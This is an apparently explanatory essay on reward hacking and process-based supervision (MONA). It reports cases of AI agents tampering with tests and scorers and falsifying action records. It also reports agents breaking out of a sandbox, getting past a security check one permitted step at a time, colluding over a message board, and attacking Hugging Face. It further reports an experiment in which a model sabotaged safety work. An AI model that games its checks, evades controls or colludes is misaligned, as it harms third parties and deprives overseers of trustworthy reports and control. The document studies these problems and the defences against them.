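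Developers may also be able to train for readability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor. It also helped models whose monitorability had not been reduced. However, the reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, and reasoning can predict a diagnosis very well without mentioning that the patient's sex influenced it.

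## Does rewarding results teach agents to game them?

In 2023 Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that language-model agents might reach human-level usefulness before people saw "any serious form of reward hacking". He was thinking of agents that pursue a goal written in plain language. Developers have since trained agents over millions of attempts on goals that a program can measure, and these agents do cheat. It is less clear whether the main cause is the reward, the length of the runs or the number of agents working together.

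### From accidents to deliberate cheating

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* recounts that earlier systems usually found loopholes by accident while trying random actions. These loopholes were either simple or took a long time to learn. Recent language models more often reason about how their work will be scored, then carry out a multi-step plan to get a high score without doing the task.

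METR saw this repeatedly in the first half of 2025 when it gave models from several developers tasks in programming and AI research. It had tried the tasks on people and other agents to check that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task set-up. Some changed the tests, and others found a stored answer that METR used to check their work. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they rejected them and showed that they knew users would not want them.

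How often a model cheated depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could read the scoring code, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a larger set of software tasks. A low rate may therefore show only that the model found no way to cheat.

A year later, one model cheated often enough to spoil a measurement of its abilities. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The aim was to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It normally counts a run with cheating as a failure (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). R&D World reports METR's results under that rule and two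 others.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Sol's estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The estimates differ so much because each depends on the task length at which the success rate drops below one half. Suppose that on ten-hour tasks a model passes honestly in 40 per cent of its runs, passes by cheating in 30 per cent and fails the rest. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent, which puts the model's horizon below ten hours. Counting it as success gives 70 per cent, and excluding the cheating runs gives 40 successes in 70 runs, or 57 per cent, both of which put the horizon above ten hours. But excluding those runs discards data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider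 any of the three estimates robust.

Christiano's forecast was wrong about the agents developers built. Models were cheating deliberately by early 2025, when they were useful to programmers but could not yet replace them. The forecast is still untested for the agents he had in mind, because the models METR tested had already been trained with reinforcement learning on results. In the comments under his post, Christiano warned that a ban on reinforcement learning would still leave plenty of reward hacking. For example, an agent can search for actions that a model of the overseer will score highly, or developers can train it to imitate its highest-scoring attempts, and both methods select for a high score regardless of how the agent got it.

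### Why impossible tasks teach cheating

The best evidence about training comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which examines how the models involved had learned. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using only the results of trying inputs and comparing outputs. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it into its submission. The copy passed, so training reinforced what the agent had done.

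In another task, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and it too was rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from training and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. Unauthorised probing of the surrounding computer systems had also become more common in one of those runs.

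Outcome-based reward works especially badly on a task like the second one, where no honest attempt can succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training rule that compares 16 attempts at the same task, though OpenAI may use a different rule. If 15 attempts fail honestly and one passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets an A of about +3.87 and each honest failure gets about −0.26. If the model can do the task, and eight attempts pass honestly, one passes by cheating and seven fail, the cheating attempt gets only about +0.88. Training therefore reinforces cheating more than four times as strongly on the impossible task.

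Catching the cheat does not help much if it then scores zero. On an impossible task, all 16 attempts score the same and training has nothing to discourage. The penalty has to be worse than an honest failure. Suppose that a detector catches cheating with probability d, that a caught cheat scores −c, and that an undetected one scores 1. If honest work succeeds with probability s, cheating has the higher expected reward when

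(1 − d) − d × c > s, which means d < (1 − s) / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 1, the detector has to catch more than a quarter of cheats to discourage cheating on a task that an agent can pass honestly half the time, and more than half of them on an impossible task. A penalty of 9 lowers those thresholds to 5 and 10 per cent. But no penalty discourages a kind of cheating that the detector always misses.

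OpenAI tries to fix tasks that can't be solved as intended, but its training runs are so large that small software faults always leave some. Deciding which shortcuts count as cheating is also hard, because people often want an agent to find a quicker way. OpenAI has closed the great majority of the loopholes it has noticed.

OpenAI tracked the same models during training, so its findings are better evidence than a comparison between companies. But the findings don't separate a model's ability to game its rewards from its inclination to do so. A model that gets better at programming will find more loopholes even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

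Comparisons between models also suggest, with exceptions, that rewarding results teaches agents to game them. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning exploit flaws in their instructions much more often than models without that training, while longer reasoning raises the rate only slightly. However, Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a small set of tests, so newer models do not necessarily cheat more.

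### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a model that learns to cheat at programming can also misbehave well outside programming. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program before any test could fail. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked.

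The model learned the tricks, as the researchers expected. But it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, including cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers gave it coding work on a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

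Preventing the model from cheating helped, as did using more varied safety training and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. When the researchers changed only the prompt in this last way, the model cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing one reinforces the other unless the prompt says cheating is acceptable.

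This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the question. With the same tasks and rewards, changing only the prompt mostly eliminated the broader misbehaviour. Rewarding results taught the model to cheat, but what else it learned depended on how the prompt presented the cheating. The researchers had supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks, so the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a released model would do such things.

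The effect also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, each in its own faulty checking program. The researchers trained open models on some of the loopholes and tested them on the others. After training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models exploited the unfamiliar loopholes more often whether or not they were prompted to, while Qwen models showed an increase only when prompted to exploit them.

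### Agents that keep trying

An agent can also cause trouble by not giving up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

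In one internal test, the model was asked to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a good method. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the problem came from a public contest whose instructions were to submit work on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and submitted its work to the contest. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

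It is doubtful that this was reward hacking, because the model did the task well and then followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. In another case, the model plainly cheated. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the scoring computer. When a security check blocked it, the model got past the check in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It told the user what it was doing. Most safety controls judge one action at a time, so a long run gives a model more chances to reach a forbidden result through permitted steps.

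Part of the trouble arose because the model got worse at remembering its instructions as a run went on. After OpenAI trained it to remember them, it stayed within bounds for longer. Forgetting instructions is not a way of gaming a reward, and an agent trained only to imitate people could forget them too.

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. It did not publish any rates or a comparison with a similar model trained on shorter tasks.

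In OpenAI's examples, "horizon" means how long an agent runs, but in Cohen's theory it means how many later rewards count when training reinforces an action. A model can run for days even if its training counted rewards only one step ahead. OpenAI's post is therefore good evidence that long runs give a model more opportunities to misbehave, but little evidence that counting later rewards in training makes a model more inclined to misbehave.

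### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day that post came out, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

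About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was comparable to Sol in scale, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices.

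ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks have no solution, because the program cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. On 8 July, after hours of work, one agent decided that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and it found a way to leave them a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

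The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI was not running that check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

Instead, the agents set out to fool the scorer they imagined. A newly started agent with a large budget took charge and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through others. Some agents tried to make their tasks solvable, while others tried to alter the record or the scoring. Some joined experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the other agents would learn from the outcome.

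The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would help them work out how the scorer worked. One agent found a way in on 11 July, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join the attack. About 700 agents eventually took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. Most of the runs ended suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

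OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR's account fits the later stages better, because by then many of the agents already had the flags and were confident that their tasks had no solution. But METR's team could not read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

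If METR is right about the motive, the incident fits Cohen's argument better than earlier cases of cheating do. The agents gave up some of their own chance of success to learn what produced the score, as his theory predicts an agent will do if it expects to gain from the knowledge. However, they were only trying to pass an assigned task, a much smaller aim than the permanent control of reward that Cohen fears.

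### Reward, long runs or company

OpenAI's findings suggest that all three played a part. OpenAI reports that the models had learned in training to cheat, to probe their surroundings and, in rare cases, to contact other agents through improvised channels. As early as May, an agent that lacked a file it needed during a training run left a note asking any other agent to upload it. During one training run, the overall rate of such contact stayed roughly level, but more serious contact, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in teamwork, where agents get better results by cooperating through an official tool.

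Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. OpenAI's tests include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. This could be because persistence leads to misconduct, or because an agent that runs for longer has more time to come across the board.

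Communication between agents probably explains the scale of the attack better than it explains the cheating. Individual agents had already copied answers and broken restrictions on their own in training. Working together, they got results that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Through the board, one agent's discovery also became a shared project within hours.

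The prompt and the scaffold also made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's products. These results, which OpenAI describes as preliminary, are encouraging for anyone who hopes to control agents through the structure around them, although the trained model still tended to attack such systems when those instructions were missing.

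The incident bears on Christiano's route as much as on the alternative. Agents divided up a hard problem, passed results on in writing and achieved more together than alone, which is how amplification is meant to work. But nobody had designed the connections between them, and the group was working against its developers. Christiano proposed guarding against an occasional bad copy by letting the other copies outvote it, but here most of the copies on the message board joined in. His argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a model that people have good reason to trust, and this model had learned to cheat in training. Still, the incident shows that copies of one model can share a fault so thoroughly that they don't check one another.

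The agents discussed their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, which helped investigators afterwards more than it had helped anyone during the attack. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify some of it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering the record wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false description that made the change look harmless. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

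Yet on 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. There was also too much material for staff to read themselves. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have a model analyse it. A developer who relies on readable messages between many agents therefore needs AI overseers to read them, and good reason to think those overseers won't side with the agents.

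This evidence does not settle how much the training horizon matters. No published experiment on a frontier model has changed only the horizon while keeping the tasks, reward and starting model the same, and none has compared rewarding results with judging single actions under the same controls. OpenAI's figures on its own training come closest, but METR did not confirm them, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants outside investigators to be able to establish whether misbehaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry of that kind could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems.

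## Can judging each step replace rewarding results?

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared long-horizon and short-sighted training on small tasks in *MONA*. They trained a model twice, giving the same steps the same scores, and changed only the training's time horizon. They wanted to prevent bad behaviour even when the overseer can't detect it.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails if a model finds a strategy that nobody understands well enough to object to. Farquhar and colleagues accept that overseers will miss some bad strategies, so they try to remove the incentive to learn any plan whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

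### Reward for one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model favour the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

MONA makes it favour the action with the highest value of

r(t) + a(t),

where r(t) is the immediate reward, as before, and a(t) is the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the overseer makes it without seeing what the action led to. The model can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step in advance.

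Theorem 3.1 in the paper makes the difference precise. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent acts at step i of a T-step task, it has a control incentive over every state of the world and every reward from step i to step T. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

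The proof uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it affects, from each state to the next one, and from each state to its reward. An agent has a control incentive over a state only if a path runs from its action through that state to a reward that counts in training. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so no such path passes through a later state. An agent at step 3 therefore gains nothing by disabling a sensor that would record what it does at step 30.

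A short-sighted agent still gains by making its overseer think well of its current action. The theorem also describes what training rewards, and a trained network may have other aims. Farquhar and colleagues add that a short-sighted agent could stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step scored well for some other reason, though they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

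### Easy tests and bad programs

In the coding experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the first model's own tests that it passed.

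Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. When it was asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged. The measured reward was high, but the model's programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. This result held across ten runs of each method with different random seeds.

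Both methods used the same two scores, one for the tests and one for the program. For example, the overseer might give thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.8, and the model's program might pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8 at the first step, so the model learns to write thorough tests and then to pass as many of them as it can.

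Scoring every step is therefore different from training a model to look only one step ahead. Much of what researchers call process supervision scores each step but still trains the model on the sum of those scores. The model learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high-scoring result, so it can still learn a bad strategy if the overseer can't recognize it as bad.

The example also depends on the overseer preferring thorough tests, even if only slightly. In his interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan pointed out that a scorer judging only correctness would give easy tests full marks, so MONA would not discourage them. Lindner agreed that the scoring model probably favoured broader tests somewhat without being told to. He thought this was realistic, since a person who couldn't judge tests precisely would still find ten copies of one test odd. MONA therefore doesn't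 need an overseer who recognises the hack, but it does need one who tends to score the hack's first step slightly below honest work.

Two details of the set-up limit how far the results apply to other models. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also penalised long programs, which raised the relative reward for short, wrong answers.

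### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. A separate model checked the summary and penalised references to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the decision scored as correct in training always matched the applicant's nationality. In 70 per cent of cases, it also matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

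With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't change its decisions. With ordinary training, the model's decisions depended on nationality, even though its text passed the check.

The third experiment used a much simpler agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. But it can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first box as well.

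Suppose the honest route takes 8 steps, while an agent that blocks the camera gets its first box in at step 14 and its second at step 20. The honest total is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the hacking total is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent that looks ahead only part of the way counts only the rewards and penalties within that range.

| Horizon in steps | Honest route | Hacking route | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
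| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.10 | Honest route |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.85 | Honest route |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.80 | Hacking |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.80 | Hacking |

Other step counts would move the point where hacking starts to earn more reward, but not change which route earns more over a whole episode. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in both boxes earns at least 1.50, while pushing in one always earns less than 1.

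With a horizon of one step and no approval, the agent would have no reason to head for the hole, so MONA adds approval to its reward. The researchers based the approval on an ideal agent that pushes in only one box. Each state's value was what that agent would still earn from there, which included nothing for a second box. At the start, a step along the honest route earns −0.01 and leaves 7 steps to go, worth 0.93, for a total of 0.92. If a step towards blocking the camera leaves the hole 9 steps away, its total is −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90.

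The results followed this pattern. MONA agents pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to work reliably, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. Agents could also look further ahead without hacking when it took more boxes to block the camera. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

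In another run, the researchers started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. The agent had found the hack before this training began, so MONA worked by changing what the agent gained from it, not merely by keeping the agent from finding it.

MONA remains untested where several agents work together. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game to see whether ordinary training would teach two agents to collude and MONA would prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The game therefore could not show a benefit from MONA.

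### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what the action leads to. In a further loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The decisions depended on nationality again, even though the training gave no credit for the agent's own later actions, because the approval for the first step was based on its outcome.

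Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rules out plans the overseer can't see the point of |
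| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only the high reward |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Prevents only hacks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

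They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that the problem starts higher up this list. An overseer who judges an action by imagining where it leads can be misled by the imagined result. In the example that Filan recalls from Ngo's post, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines a finished book that sells well, without realising that it sells well because it is effective propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a long manipulation, even though the training optimises only one step ahead.

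Lindner accepted that a model behaving like this could get the highest possible score under MONA. But he doubted that training would produce one, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange for the task and score lower than ordinary good work. Filan replied that a hack gets approved when the overseer foresees that it will earn high reward but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the hack, and one who also foresees the method will disapprove. Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases apart from prediction markets. Filan suggested that an AI might set up a company or program to pursue a goal, where the overseer can tell that it will succeed but not how. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing the approval signal and said his team had no general answer.

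Ngo also doubted that the short horizon did much to prevent bad behaviour, because an overseer who would notice it when scoring single steps could also notice it during ordinary training by watching just as carefully. The coding experiment is good evidence against this. The scoring model missed the problem with easy tests under both methods, but the coding model learned to exploit it only under ordinary training.

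Ngo's other point is harder to answer. When an agent sends an email, an overseer in ordinary training can wait for the response before rewarding the agent, but under short-sighted training the overseer must decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Ngo asked why an overseer who decides by predicting the response shouldn't look at the real one instead. One reader answered that people judge most actions by habits and rules of thumb, not by forecasting results. For instance, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, without working out the consequences. The same reader expected amplification or debate to make the overseer more capable than the agent, so that it could recognise good steps for reasons of its own. Ngo agreed that this was the crux and thought the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification.

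In practice, the overseer would often be a trained model, which makes its own mistakes. Heath (2026) examined this problem in the box-and-camera world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA agents in none, and MONA agents did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

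Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. His best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from single runs. Cheating requires pushing two boxes, and an agent that has barely learned to push one has little chance to do it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also has to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA was appealing because nobody needed to detect hacking.

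### What can still go wrong in a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Telling users what they want to hear is another one-step hack, since a single reply is enough to earn a chatbot a good rating.

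Lindner argues for concentrating on longer hacks because they give a model more ways to mislead its overseer and can lead to situations that nobody understands. Developers can shorten the steps until they can judge each one, but each step must also be too short for the agent to do serious harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues think this limit could become a severe constraint for a very capable system, and nobody knows how short the steps would need to be.

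Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that a lot can happen inside a single step. He distinguishes Ought's proposal, which keeps each piece of hidden processing small, from Karnofsky's, which does not. Under Karnofsky's version, an AI could think for five hours without anyone seeing its thoughts and then propose an email. This still counts as process-based supervision as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours and training never rewards it for what happened after the email was sent.

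Byrnes agreed that judging each step solves the intended problem, because it keeps training from strengthening a habit of grabbing money or influence just because it had worked. But training would teach the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, and its explanations might become disinformation where the overseer couldn't check them. He accepted Karnofsky's view that this is far less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power.

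His main worry was that training could give the AI goals nobody intended. Predicting the future helps an AI predict what an overseer will approve of, because the overseer's expectations are related to what really happens. The AI may therefore come to care about later events as well as the next judgement. Training would correct this concern whenever it led to less approval. But in familiar situations, caring about good long-term results would usually help the AI win approval, so training would strengthen the concern. In a new situation, pursuing those results might no longer win approval, and if the AI then did something irreversible, the correction would come too late.

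Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes one incentive to hack and can't guarantee that a model has no others. Karnofsky suggested that misleading stand-ins for the intended goal might be less of a problem under process-based reward than under outcome-based reward. Byrnes thought this could be true, but that it would only show outcome-based reward to be even worse. He was assuming an AI that learns somewhat like the human brain, and told readers who expected something more like AutoGPT to form their own view. He would mostly have shared Karnofsky's optimism about a powerful system that had learned almost everything by imitating human text, but he doubted that anyone could build one.

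### What short-sighted training gives up

In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have foreseen its value. The method is designed to exclude strategies that nobody understands, including good ones.

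Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example less damaging than it seems. People would not have come up with the move, but when Lee returned to the board he took it seriously, and so did the commentators. A strong overseer might have given it a fair score. Some openings Go programs have discovered are harder cases, since a person sees the point only after playing out about ten more moves. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but his team had not tried it. The experiment would provide good evidence of how much performance is lost by using the method, because Go has an exact measure of strength and a correct reward for comparison.

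Suppose an expert usually plays A and would earn 5 afterward, but would earn 7 after playing B. An agent that imitates the expert plays A. If the approval is the expert's expected later reward, a MONA agent plays B, and it can improve on the expert's choice at every later step. The paper proves that, with perfect training and such approval, MONA always does at least as well as the expert. If the approval came from a perfect player, MONA would play perfectly too. The method's potential therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. This fits Christiano's plan, in which each new model helps form a stronger overseer for the next.

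Byrnes expected judging each step to make the AI much less capable, because the overseer would lack context. He asked the reader to imagine writing emails while firmly believing that the world will end just before each one is sent, and that only the boss's opinion of it matters. Such a writer doesn't care whether the project succeeds, so the boss has to know everything that would help it.

Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. The overseer has to be able to pick this question out from a thousand or a million similar, reasonable ones as the one that moves the project forward. Byrnes thought this might take almost as much work as doing the project up to that point. He expected the AI to be especially bad at taking steps just to find something out, since people often can't explain why a particular inquiry seems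 worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues allow for the AI to explain its proposals, but they warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely. The explanation gives the overseer the missing context, but the AI would learn to distort it. Lindner was more hopeful. He finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one, and often approves of students' ideas that he would not have had. He thought a model trained on his judgements could become a much better researcher than he is, and that training on better researchers' judgements could make it better still. He hoped MONA could go far enough past human level to be useful, for instance in AI safety research, but he did not claim it could match the best that outcome-based training might achieve with a correct reward.

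Byrnes and Lindner disagree about how large the gap is between judging a step and thinking of it. A short research proposal contains most of what an overseer needs to judge it. Deep in a long project, much of that information may be in the agent's working notes, and an overseer who read them all would be redoing much of the work. Splitting the task into parts that make sense by themselves would help, so how much work process-based reward takes depends partly on how well tasks decompose.

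### Process rewards in practice

Researchers first used step-by-step feedback largely to improve models' reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps and needed less labelling, but feedback on steps was better at preventing faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used people's judgements to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. It picked out correct solutions to harder mathematical problems better than a model trained only on final answers. They used it to choose among finished solutions, so their results give little evidence about what happens when a model trains against such scores for a long time.

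While developing R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because models did not label steps well enough and people can't label enough of them. Third, the model under training learns to exploit the reward model, which developers then have to retrain, using more resources. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra resources in large-scale reinforcement learning.

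These practical objections are serious, and they would also apply to MONA if a trained model gave the approval. But DeepSeek was working mostly on problems where a program could check the final answer, and scoring steps helps least on those problems.

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (October 2026) worked out exactly when process rewards preserve the best outcome. Every model that maximizes total process reward also gets the best outcome if, and only if, in every situation, all the actions that lead to the highest total process reward also lead to the best final outcome. The scores for single steps can be wrong as long as no worse action leads to the highest total.

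The experiment used small models that had to guess a hidden answer. Before guessing, a model could call tools that gave uncertain clues, but each call reduced the reward for a correct guess. The task was simple enough to compute the best strategy exactly. Models trained on the final reward came close to that strategy, while models trained on the immediate progress from each call behaved as though every call were their last. Such a model can undervalue a weak tool when one clue from it would never change the model's guess but two would.

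Wu and colleagues then gave each call more credit for later progress by raising γ, the weight on the next step's progress. At γ = 0, the models followed the one-step strategy. They began to resemble the best strategy more closely at a γ somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The condition held in all the test situations once γ passed a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed the same contrast between rewarding outcomes and rewarding immediate progress when given descriptions of the tools in ordinary English.

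This shows the performance lost when both the training and the step scores ignore later steps. It doesn't test MONA, whose approval is supposed to take later steps into account. It also assumes that the measured outcome is the true goal. In DeepMind's coding task, easy tests and bad programs produced the best measured outcome, and they would still have scored best under a process reward that met Wu and colleagues' condition. Developers can use the condition to avoid losing performance if they trust their measure of success, but they may want a process reward that violates it if they don't.

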